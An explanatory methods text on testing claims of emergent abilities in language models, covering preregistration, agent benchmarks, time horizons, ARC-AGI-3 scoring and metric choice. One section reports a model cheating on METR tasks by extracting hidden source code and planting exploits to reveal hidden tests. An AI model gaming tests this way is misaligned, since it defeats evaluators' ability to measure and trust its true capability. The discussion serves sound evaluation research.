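An outsider can fix a plan before a company releases its next model, though not before the company trains it. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) give a procedure for this in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. The researcher develops the experiment on current models, registers it with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs it on the first qualifying model to appear. The researcher can't tune the prompt to that model because they have no access to it when they register.

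The rule has to be precise enough for a stranger to decide whether a new model qualifies. Thomas and colleagues accepted general-purpose chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that were available through the service OpenRouter, and excluded small and specialised versions. They registered on 25 March 2026, and the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out on 31 March. Counting from a random day in the ten months they studied, the median wait for the next model was 10.3 days.

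They also adapted the AsPredicted questions. The answers have to include the exact prompt, the sampling settings, the definition of a valid output, and the share of invalid outputs at which the researcher drops a model and moves to the next. In their own study, they retried once after each invalid output, dropped the output if the retry also failed, and discarded any model if more than half of its outputs were invalid. As the addition example shows, dropping outputs is risky in an emergence study because small models usually produce more invalid ones.

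The procedure is better suited to forecasting a score than to testing a claim about scale. Companies rarely disclose the size of a closed model, and the next model may be smaller than the last. An outsider can register that the next OpenAI flagship will score between 60% and 70% on a new test, but a score outside that range would not show that size was the cause. Waiting for a larger model in a given family can also take far longer than ten days.

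### A registered search for jumps

In the preprint *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a real search for jumps with registered hypotheses. The team, from the company Cylingo, promised to release its data and code on publication. It tested 49 models from eight families in conversations with simulated users who wanted emotional support. Language models then scored the replies from 1 to 10 on nine kinds of behaviour, such as holding back advice when someone only wants a listener.

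The researchers wrote down ten hypotheses before scoring the main batches of data. Six turned out to be false, two were supported and one was partly supported. The researchers deferred the tenth.

Several of the hypotheses concerned steps between model sizes rather than generations. The researchers measured these steps with Cliff's δ, which is the chance that a random score from the larger model is higher than one from the smaller, minus the chance of the reverse. They predicted that restraint with advice would jump at particular steps, such as from 9 to 27 billion parameters in the Qwen3.5 family, with a δ of at least 0.55, or 0.50 under a weaker version. The values in four families were 0.05, 0.11, 0.21 and 0.40, so the prediction failed in all four. They also predicted that safe handling of a crisis would jump between the smallest sizes, but even the smallest models scored near the maximum.

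They had also predicted that emotional calibration, meaning how well a reply matches the user's mood, would improve gradually. But the largest step in each of the four families had a δ between 0.53 and 0.91, and they declared the prediction definitively false. That verdict is too strong, because nobody tested the sizes in between. The appendix also cites one step in each family as an example of a δ of at least 0.5, yet two of the four values are below that, at 0.37 and 0.05.

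Their plan for detecting emergence was stricter. A strong claim required agreement between three methods, each significant at the 1% level: a power law with a break, an algorithm that searches for change points, and a search for a bend in a flexible curve. Requiring agreement makes sense, since the change-point algorithm alone reported 42 jumps and 8 drops in 63 series. But the broken power law needs at least five model sizes, and the Qwen3.5 series to which they fitted scaling curves had three, so no result in that series could have passed. They admit that they couldn't fit this curve and promise to add sizes, but their verdicts on the size hypotheses rest on Cliff's δ. They would have found the problem before registration if they had run the whole analysis on simulated scores with the real number of models.

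The study also contains a case of ambiguous outputs that varied with model size. Some Qwen3.5 models wrote their private reasoning into the reply, which lowered their scores. The rate was 72% in the model with 4 billion parameters, 43% with 9 billion, 28% with 27 billion, and zero in the largest model. Scores plotted against size would therefore rise partly because the fault disappeared. When the researchers removed the affected conversations, one comparison between two types of model reversed, and they reclassified the hypothesis it tested as exploratory.

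On 25 May 2026 they registered eleven more predictions, mostly about new generations of models, and promised to report every result in the final version. Some of these have numerical ranges, but several would be hard to count as forecasts:

- They predicted a restraint score between 5.5 and 7.5 for GPT-5.5 and described it as a future release. Thomas and colleagues date that model to 24 April, and Huang and colleagues were already using it to play the user in their conversations.
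- They predicted a fall in restraint for GLM-5 if its developer had trained it heavily to be helpful. The main text already reports a gain of 1.66 points over an earlier model in the family.
- One prediction gives different ranges depending on how the developer trained the model, which outsiders may be unable to find out.
- For Claude Opus 4.8 they predicted 6.8 to 8.2, but only a score below 6.5 or above 8.5 counts as a miss. A score of 8.3 would be neither a hit nor a miss.

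They did keep the Opus prediction unchanged after new data undermined the reasoning behind it, which is good practice.

Huang and colleagues say their credibility rests on complete reporting and not on an outside registry. The six failures support their credibility, since a list invented after the results would probably have looked better. But readers can't check that a list is complete if the only record of it is internal.

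### Does preregistration work?

In a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 67% admitted to selective reporting and 54% to presenting a hypothesis as if they had held it before seeing the results. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, cite these figures and suggest a similar survey in machine learning.

Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use their two-part form while predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers. The form changed some decisions. One student came to prefer a different way of filling in missing values but used the registered one anyway. Another wanted to register two versions of the problem, which would have needed a rule for choosing between them. Five of the six students saw benefits in the form.

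The researchers then asked what the students would do if the test result was worse than expected. Three said they would keep to the plan. The other three described changes that involved reusing the test data, which can make the final score look too good unless the paper reports the reuse. They had already completed a form meant to prevent this, so the study is better evidence that the problem is common than that the form solves it. The study was also small, had no comparison group and asked about an imagined situation.

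In a larger test, Thomas and colleagues chose two questions whose true answers they knew, tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models, and looked for false findings. One question was which of two daily food diaries had fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories about half the time, so they counted any result of 53% or more as a false finding. When they repeated the 44 false findings on the next model, 32 (73%) disappeared. In the preregistered part of the study, which covered both questions, six of seven disappeared.

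Luck explains most of the result on the food diaries. Only 44 of the 184 valid results for that question reached 53%, so a result picked at random would have fallen short 76% of the time. A prompt that had produced a false finding on one model was hardly more likely than any other to produce one on the next. Preregistration is meant to remove lucky findings, and a fresh test removes them, but testing the same model on new diaries might have removed just as many.

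### Registered reports

In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan before the researcher has any results. If they accept it, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results, as long as the researcher follows the plan and reports any departures. An ordinary preregistration has no reviewers and no promise of publication, so a researcher can lodge it and then drop the study without reporting it if the curve turns out smooth.

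Bell and Kampman say that registered reports have helped psychologists publish more null results. Comparisons with ordinary papers are hard to interpret, though, because researchers who choose registered reports may be more careful or may test less likely hypotheses. Hofman and colleagues raise a similar concern about preregistration in general.

For an emergence study, the main advantage of having the plan reviewed before the experiment is that a reviewer could spot a fault before anyone pays for the computing. A competent reviewer would have noticed that Huang and colleagues had too few model sizes for one of their methods. The drawback is that review takes time, and if a company releases the larger model before it is finished, the researcher can no longer prove that the forecast was blind. Lodging an ordinary preregistration on the day of submission mostly solves this.

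When *Preregistering NLP Research* was published in 2021, its authors knew of no language-processing journal that offered registered reports. Machine-learning conferences have held workshops on the idea, but Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, saw no sign that the workshops had changed normal practice.

### Objections from language research

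Søgaard and colleagues present the arguments as a dialogue between two invented philosophers and assume that reviewers assess each plan. They worry most about exploration. Much good research starts with curiosity about a model, and a field that rewards registered studies may push students towards safe hypotheses. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, whom *Preregistering NLP Research* quotes, wrote that they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses in advance. The usual reply is that researchers can label such work exploratory and then register a follow-up on new data.

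Much language research lacks new data because hundreds of papers reuse the same datasets. A researcher can therefore look at existing results, form a hypothesis and then register it as if it were a prediction. The case for preregistration is stronger for emergence studies than for the field as a whole, because every new model produces outputs that nobody has seen.

A plain preregistration causes less delay and extra work than a registered report. Van Miltenburg and colleagues write in *Preregistering NLP Research* that, in their experience, it adds little work to a project because researchers have to make the same decisions anyway. Some of Hofman's students, however, named time as an obstacle. In the addition example, most of the effort goes into choosing the null curve and the decision rule, which the study would need anyway to test the claim.

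Computing requirements are a reason both for and against preregistration. Confirming a result takes extra runs, but a badly designed experiment on a large model wastes far more computing. If the developer is going to train the model anyway, a preregistered addition test requires extra computing only for the evaluation.

Researchers also fear that a rival will take their idea. Private registration prevents this, and the timestamp later shows who had the idea first. Søgaard and colleagues point out that a group might also use a public plan to claim a topic, discourage others from working on it, and then never run the study. Private plans avoid that, but two groups may unknowingly do the same work. For a claim about emergence this is no great loss, because two independent tests provide stronger evidence than one.

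Another objection is that preregistration could increase the temptation to adjust the analysis, because people will defend a prediction they have publicly committed to. Researchers can reduce that temptation by registering what they will conclude from each possible score, as in the table of conclusions for the addition study.

Søgaard and colleagues also doubt that preregistration would make negative results easier to establish. One success shows that a technique can work, but showing that it never works would require trying every setting. This objection holds for the broad claim that an ability never emerges, but the preregistration form covers only one model family, one prompt and one range of model sizes. Within those limits, a smooth curve is a clear negative result.

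Preregistration also can't make up for a weak theory. If the null curve is wrong, the study will test the wrong thing even if the researcher follows the plan exactly. Preregistration doesn't show whether the result depends on details of the plan, either. Bell and Kampman recommend a multiverse analysis, in which the researcher repeats the test under every reasonable set of choices and reports all the results. The three extra prompts in the addition form are a small version of this.

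Søgaard and colleagues conclude that the field should require preregistration only where a false result would do serious harm, as in medical or legal applications. They add that developers of very large models should perhaps have to preregister too, because few others can afford to repeat the work.

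## Scoring agents on long tasks

The addition test is easy to register because each question has one short answer. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, such as by running commands on a computer or pressing keys in a game. It may take hundreds of actions before it succeeds or fails. Scoring only the final outcome creates the same problem as scoring long answers by exact match, but with steps instead of tokens.

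If p is now the success rate of each step, the formula p^L gives a completion rate of p^32 for a task of 32 independent steps.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps | Average number of steps completed | Task length with a 50% chance of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.03 | 8.7 | 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 15.3 | 14 steps |
| 0.98 | 0.52 | 23.3 | 34 steps |

The averages assume that an attempt ends at the first failed step. An increase of eight percentage points in reliability per step raises the chance of completing the whole task from 3% to 52%. That can look like a new ability, especially because the least reliable agent has about a 70% chance of failing every time in ten attempts.

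### Why steps are neither equal nor independent

Suppose an agent succeeds 99% of the time on 31 of a task's 32 steps but only 10% of the time on step 17. It then completes the task in 7% of attempts, far below the 29% that the average success rate per step would predict. The same thing happens in multiplication when a model is less accurate on some digits of the product than on others. If the next model raises success on step 17 to 90% and changes nothing else, completion rises to 66%. This improvement is real, but it comes from one step rather than the whole task.

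Agents can also notice a mistake and try again. If each failed step gets one retry at the same odds, the success rate per step rises from 0.90 to 0.99, and the completion rate for the whole task rises from 3% to 72%. But an early mistake may also make a later step fail, as when an agent copies a password wrongly at step 4 and needs it at step 20.

Tasks that take people a similar amount of time can vary widely in difficulty for a model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR now runs each task six times. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would give the same result all six times.

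### Partial credit on a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test how well agents carry out cyberattacks. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In AISI's April 2026 results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and its Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

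The earlier model was already getting halfway by step count, although the ability seemed to appear from nothing when judged by full completion. If all steps were equally hard and independent, averages of 16 and 22 steps would correspond to success rates of 0.953 and 0.976 per step, so a small gain in reliability could explain the change. But at those rates the models would have completed the task 22% and 46% of the time, and both did worse. Some late steps may be harder than the early ones, although the later model's 3 successes in 10 attempts are not far from 46%.

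In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed this network in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI took the Mythos result as a sign that later versions of a model can differ meaningfully from earlier ones. The results on this network alone are weak evidence for that, because if both versions had a true completion rate of 45%, their results would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a second network, in 3 of 10 attempts, that no model had completed before.

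Like other proxies, partial credit is most useful while the measured rate of full completion is still zero. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true completion rate of up to 28%, so they give little information about how close an agent is to completing the task. The average number of steps completed can distinguish an agent that fails immediately from one that fails near the end.

Agents with the same average can finish at very different rates, though. The agent with the weak step 17 averages 16 steps and finishes 7% of its attempts, while an agent with the same average that is equally likely to succeed at each step finishes 22%. The count also depends on how the evaluator divides the task. Splitting reconnaissance into five steps instead of one gives it five times the credit. An agent that finds a shortcut may finish the attack with a low count, and a developer who trains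 on the count may get an agent that completes easy steps and never finishes.

For a claim about risk, full completion should be the target metric, because an intruder who has completed 31 steps may still have obtained nothing of value. The step count can serve as a proxy under the same conditions as edit distance. Researchers can make it more informative by also reporting how many attempts reached each step and how many passed it, since this would show any bottleneck.

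Few attempts reach the late steps, so the researcher can start some attempts halfway, with the first 16 steps already done. If an agent completes the first half in 30% of attempts and the second half in 30% of attempts that start there, its estimated success rate on the whole task is 9%. This assumes that the agent is as likely to complete the second half after doing the first half itself as it is from the prepared starting point.

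### Time horizons

METR avoids partial credit by using tasks of many lengths. Its suite has about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person a second and the longest more than 20 hours. The agent attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR then fits a logistic curve:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent's fitted success rate is 50%. The fitted h and β are the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable, with less weight on each task in a large group of similar ones. If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures human working time, and the agent itself usually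 works for much less time.

An agent's horizon, the task length it completes half the time, can rise gradually even when its completion rate on one fixed task jumps. In the table of step products, the horizon goes from 7 steps to 14 to 34, roughly in inverse proportion to the error rate. Measuring a horizon requires easy, medium and hard tasks, and the estimate becomes unreliable when an agent can do nearly all of them. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current suite.

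Near that limit, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. METR (2026) describes a test on Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was 12 hours. Changing the data so that the model passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes lowered the horizon to 9 hours. The horizon fell even though the model's record improved, because the curve was steeper without the failures on easy tasks. Using other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from just under 12 hours to a little over 7.

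These changes mostly stay within METR's published intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. But they can alter a trend as well as a single value. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite in January, the horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55% and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which made progress look faster. Horizons measured on another group's tasks may not be comparable with METR's. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a horizon between 8 minutes and an hour for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, but it used different tasks and the model answered without written reasoning.

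### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026, cheating made it almost impossible to state a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

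| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Assumption about an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | It would have failed |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | It would have gone like the attempts that remain |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | It would have succeeded |

METR does not consider any of the three values robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. It also probably overstates the model's ability if agents cheat mainly when they cannot find an honest solution. Counting cheating as failure is the cautious way to measure honest ability, but it understates that ability if the model could have solved the task honestly and took the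 easier way.

The rule for scoring cheating matters for emergence because the rate of cheating may change with model size. If only the largest model in a family can find an exploit, counting cheating as success creates a jump in the score at that size, and counting it as failure can make the largest model look worse than a smaller one. The best remedy is to close the exploit and rerun the task for every model. When that is impossible, researchers should report the score under both rules, along with the cheating rate at each size. METR suspects that prompts and task wording also influence the rate, so researchers should state in the instructions which methods are forbidden.

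### A score that squares efficiency

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 short turn-based games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Each game has several levels. If b is the median number of actions that first-time human players needed to finish a level, and a is the agent's number, then

level score = min(1.15, (b/a)²)

An unfinished level scores zero. The game score is an average of the level scores weighted by level number, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1. This score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent finished. An agent that finishes the first four of five levels can get at most 10/15, or 67%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

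This score is nonlinear in the number of actions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the example of an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline and scores 25%. If the baseline is 10 actions and successive versions of an agent need 40, 30, 20 and 10, their scores are 6%, 11%, 25% and 100%. Each new version uses ten fewer actions than the one before, but the final reduction raises the score by 75 percentage points.

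ARC Prize squares the ratio to separate near-human play from trial and error. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the rule penalizes exploratory actions as much as any others, although a player without instructions has to explore. A researcher looking for emergence should also plot a/b for each level and mark unfinished levels separately.

The score also depends on where the cap is applied. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the 1.15 cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 132%, although the text gives a maximum of 115%. The version above comes from *VISTA* (2026), whose results use the official scoring program. Under that version, an agent with the maximum score on the first four levels of a five-level game could take 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100%. If the cap were applied before squaring, it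 could take 68% more. Attaching the scoring program to the registration makes clear which calculation applies.

ARC Prize also changed the rule after seeing results. The baseline had been the second-best human player on each level, with scores capped at 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one lucky human run could set the baseline, and that a player who was far better than the baseline on every level but one still lost points. Both are good reasons, and ARC Prize puts the effect at about half a percentage point. The effect on a stronger agent can be much larger. If the second-best player needed 20 actions on a level and the median player needed 30, the score of an agent that needs 40 rises from 25% to 56%.

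### Two scores on the same day

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It supplies what the model sees, carries out the model's actions and determines how much the model remembers. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and summarises long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed.

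| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each the best score across six effort settings, and they come from different settings. At maximum effort, changing the harness changed the score by 36 points. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the difference between 98.0% and 99.9% may be due to chance, and it is hard to say why the model scored higher in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort.

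Comparing scores from different harnesses can make an advance look larger than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had itself published, set Astra's 99.9% in one harness against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in another. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain.

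OpenAI had already objected to the Standard harness in July. In its own test, reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness retained the model's reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. OpenAI argues that these settings match how people use the model. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that one standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

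Both positions are reasonable because they concern different claims. Someone who wants to know what a model can do should use the harness that gives the best performance. A study of scale needs the same harness for every model size, but even a shared harness may not be neutral. If it discards reasoning that only the larger models use well, it can understate a real improvement with scale. A harness built for particular games is even less neutral. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

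### What to register for an agent

These entries would suit a study of a 32-step task and would go into part A of the registration form.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Harness | One version for all models, code attached. Keeps all reasoning and summarises messages beyond 150,000 tokens. |
| Attempts | 40 per model, all counted. The result is the share completed. |
| Budget | 100 million tokens or 24 hours per attempt, whichever runs out first. Results also given at 10 million. |
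| Partial credit | Number of steps completed, as a secondary result. List of steps attached. |
| Cheating | Counts as failure. Two people who do not know the model's size judge every flagged attempt. Score also given with cheating as success. |
| Broken tasks and crashes | Rerun only if the log shows a fault outside the agent. A broken step invalidates the attempts of every model, not just one. |

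Forty attempts per model are about enough to distinguish a 30% completion rate from a 60% one. The preregistration entry should also rule out reporting the best attempt. An agent with a 19% completion rate has an 88% chance of finishing at least once in ten tries, so "the model completed the task" can describe an agent that usually fails.

The budget can create a jump by itself. If a small model needs 120 million tokens to do what a large one does with 80 million, a token limit between those amounts will make only the small model fail. AISI plots steps completed against tokens spent, so readers can see whether an agent was still making progress when it stopped. Researchers must also apply the limit stated in their plan. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, but every published Astra run cost more than $17,000.

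The plan needs a rule for when to rerun crashed attempts, because people look harder for a reason to rerun an attempt when it fails. If an agent completes 30% of its attempts and the researcher reruns half of the failures but none of the successes, its score rises to about 40%. Faulty tasks raise a similar problem, since evaluators are most likely to inspect a task when a strong model unexpectedly fails it. Repairing only those tasks favours the strong model. Tasks also change for ordinary reasons, and ARC Prize lists new versions of at least 14 of its 25 public games. The plan should therefore name the version of every task, and researchers should retest all the models after any repair.

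## Reading the results when the metrics disagree

When a study uses several metrics, some may jump while others change smoothly. The target metric still determines whether the registered claim holds, but the others help explain the result, because different causes produce different combinations of jumps and smooth curves.

| Result | What the researcher may conclude | What to test next |
|---|---|---|
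| The target jumps, while the linear proxy is smooth and close to its forecast | The scoring rule explains the jump, provided that the proxy also implies the target's new score | A model of intermediate size; the same conversion from proxy to target in another family |
| The target and the proxy both jump | The scoring rule is not the main cause, but the answer format, the training data or one unusual run still could be | Other answer formats; questions split by difficulty; the model's internal workings |
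| The proxy improves while the target stays at chance | Nothing yet about the ability | Whether learning the answer format would explain the gain; more samples per question |
| The average is smooth while subsets jump | The average is predictable, but narrower abilities may not be | The same subsets with new questions and new training runs |
| Only some training runs jump | Size changes the chance of learning the task | More runs on both sides of the jump; several continuations of one run |

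### The target jumps and the proxy does not

A researcher can attribute the target's rise to the scoring rule only if the proxy changes smoothly and also implies the score that the target reached. In the earlier example with five-token answers, a fall in edit distance from 1.5 to 0.5 implies a rise in exact match from 17% to 59%. If the researcher measures about 59%, the scoring rule accounts for the whole rise.

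In the registered addition test, the forecast for the largest model was an exact match of 16% and an average edit distance of 1.5 digits. Suppose the edit distance is 1.5, but exact match is 45%. Then only 55% of the answers are wrong instead of the predicted 84%, but the wrong answers are off by an average of 2.7 digits instead of 1.8. The model makes as many digit errors as expected but concentrates them in fewer answers.

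The scoring rule can't explain that, because it was the same for both numbers. Perhaps the model has learned to carry, so it now gets either the whole sum right or most of it wrong. Sorting the wrong answers by type, as the form already requires, would help test this, as would the log-likelihood of the correct answer, which accounts for the dependence between digits.

### Both metrics jump

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence that some jumps still appear when the metric changes. The researchers trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, using the same architecture and the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens.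 The other 28 had at most 6 billion parameters and were trained on at most 500 billion tokens.

The researchers used 12 datasets, one English and one Chinese for each of six kinds of task. When they plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size, points from models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a large model trained for a short time if their losses were equal. On most tasks, the points did not fall on the same curve when plotted against compute.

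On eight datasets, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, the GSM8K mathematics problems, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three longer runs stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores climbed gradually. None of the models with shorter training got clearly above chance.

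Du and colleagues therefore redefine an emergent ability as one that models with higher pretraining loss lack and models with lower loss have. Their definition can also account for thresholds in model size. For a fixed number of training tokens, they use the scaling law

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and N₀ and α are constants. If the ability appears at a loss of η, it appears at a size of

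N = N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α)

A small error in the loss threshold can cause a large error in the required size. For instance, if L∞ is 1.7 and α is 0.3, lowering the threshold from 2.2 to 2.15 raises the required size by 42%.

To test whether the choice of metric caused the bend, the researchers rescored the MMLU and C-Eval checkpoints with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. Both also bent at about 2.2. The Brier score had been improving before that point, but only towards 0.75, the score for a uniform guess.

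### Does a continuous metric settle it?

A critic can reply that neither continuous metric is linear. Du and colleagues divide the probability of the correct option by the total probability of the listed options. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2024 that this division makes scores harder to predict from compute, so it may also create the bend.

This reply is right about linearity, but the share has no threshold near chance. Suppose that the three wrong options are equally likely, and let m be the margin, meaning the log-likelihood of the correct option minus that of a wrong one. The correct option's share is then

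1 / (1 + 3e^(−m))

| Margin m | 0 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option's share | 25% | 25.8% | 26.9% | 35.5% | 47.5% |

The share starts to rise as soon as the margin does, and at chance it rises at three-quarters of its maximum rate. Steady growth in the margin would therefore be visible from the beginning. A long flat stretch means that, on average, models did not favour the correct option.

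The log-likelihood of the correct option might still improve smoothly throughout training. Du and colleagues discuss a study by Xia and colleagues in which this happened on nearly all BIG-Bench tasks. But the log-likelihood of the wrong options improved too, and the two separated only at the end of training. The early gains therefore probably came from the model learning the format or style of the text.

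Wu and Lo (2025) partly test the reply in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They scored 56 open models with a variant of the Brier score that uses only the correct option, with and without the division by the total. Without the division, the sharp rise disappeared on BIG-Bench's arithmetic and Persian question-answering tasks, but MMLU scores still stayed flat and then rose sharply.

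The reply may hold for some tasks, but it fails this test on MMLU. The test is weaker than it looks, because the prompt included five solved examples, which probably led most models to put nearly all their probability on the letters A to D. The total probability on those letters would then already be close to 1, so dividing by it would change little.

The answer format may matter more than the division. In the model-ladder study by Bhagia and colleagues, accuracy on lettered questions rose abruptly on every task at once, but a forecast from small models worked when the researchers scored the text of the options instead. The bend at 2.2 could likewise be the point where models learn to give the letter of an answer they already rate as more likely. Du and colleagues have some evidence against this, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice prompt, improved from the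 start. They think MMLU differs because its questions are harder.

Calculating the margin for each question at each checkpoint, once for the letters and once for the full text of the options, would decide the matter. If the text margin grows steadily while the letter margin stays at zero until 2.2, the models were gaining knowledge that the lettered test could not detect. If both margins stay at zero and then start to change at the same point, the bend does not depend on the lettered format. The researcher should also look at single questions, since margins that grow in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

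### The proxy improves while the target stays at chance

In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's BIG-Bench outputs with the Brier score and found that the jumps disappeared. Du and colleagues argue that this result shows a proxy improving without any gain in ability. They suspect that the published scores were divided by the number of options, because the smallest model's score of 0.25 on Swahili proverbs would otherwise be too good. On that scale, guessing would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.16 on the four tasks, and only the largest model did better than guessing.

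If they are right, the smaller models' scores improved smoothly only because the models guessed with less confidence, and the ability still appeared at the largest size. That would greatly weaken the LaMDA comparison. Their argument relies on values read off a published graph, so a better test would be to recalculate the scores and mark the level expected from guessing.

Edit distance can mislead in a similar way. On a BIG-Bench task that asks models to unscramble a word, Wu and Lo found that edit distance improved steadily among the smaller models and then levelled off, while exact match rose sharply only in larger ones. The smaller models' answers were dozens of tokens away from the target. Since the target is a single word, most of that distance must have come from extra text. The early improvement therefore mainly reflects models learning to give shorter answers.

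A researcher who sees this pattern should first compare the proxy score with the score a model would get for format alone. If the proxy score is clearly better, the researcher should convert it into a predicted target score and draw enough samples to detect the predicted rate. For example, a small model with a predicted success rate of 1 in 1,000 should succeed about ten times in 10,000 attempts, and if it never succeeds, the conversion is wrong.

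### What an average can hide

A flat average can hide changes in performance within groups of questions. Wu and Lo sorted the MMLU questions into ten groups by how well models below the performance jump had done on them. As training compute increased, performance on the hardest questions fell and then recovered, forming a U shape. Performance on the easiest questions rose, fell and then rose again, a pattern they call an inverted U followed by steady improvement. They found similar patterns on five BIG-Bench tasks, although the effect was mild for analogies.

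An invented example shows how the two groups can produce a jump. The numbers are the probability of the correct option.

| | Smallest model | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Hard half | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| All questions | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Wu and Lo think hard questions contain distractions that attract medium-sized models. One MMLU question asks which way heat doesn't flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the correct answer, from cold to hot without external energy, a probability of 0.18. They gave 0.29 to the answer that would be right without the word "doesn't". But they also gave 0.29 to another wrong answer, so missing the negation doesn't fully explain the result.

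Sorting the questions by difficulty could also produce part of the pattern, because Wu and Lo defined difficulty using scores from some of the same models that they then plotted. In one of their examples, an easy question about what people make from cacao seeds, Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters assigned probabilities of 0.37, 0.71 and 0.32 to the correct answer. On a hard question about craters, the probabilities were 0.17, 0.02 and 0.14. The middle model may guess more confidently than the other two. If so, sorting questions by whether its guesses were right would produce an inverted U for the questions it got right and a U for those it got wrong.

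Luck that differs between models should mostly cancel across this many models, but accuracy on the hardest groups of questions was near zero, far below chance. The models must therefore share some preferences, either for tempting wrong answers or for a particular letter. Shuffling the options would distinguish between these explanations. Sorting the questions by the results of half the models and plotting the accuracy of the other half would show how much of the U comes from the sorting. Wu and Lo report that the shapes were absent on three tasks without a jump, but small models guess less on those tasks, which makes the tasks an imperfect control.

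#### Forecasting from the two groups

Wu and Lo also used the groups to predict the jump, with a method they call Slice-and-Sandwich:

1. Take only the models below the jump, and sort the questions into easy, medium and hard.
2. Fit a curve of performance against the logarithm of compute for the easy questions, and another for the hard ones. The easy curve is a polynomial of degree 5 and the hard one a parabola.
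3. Extend both curves to larger models and average them.
4. Convert the result into accuracy with a straight line fitted to the smaller models.

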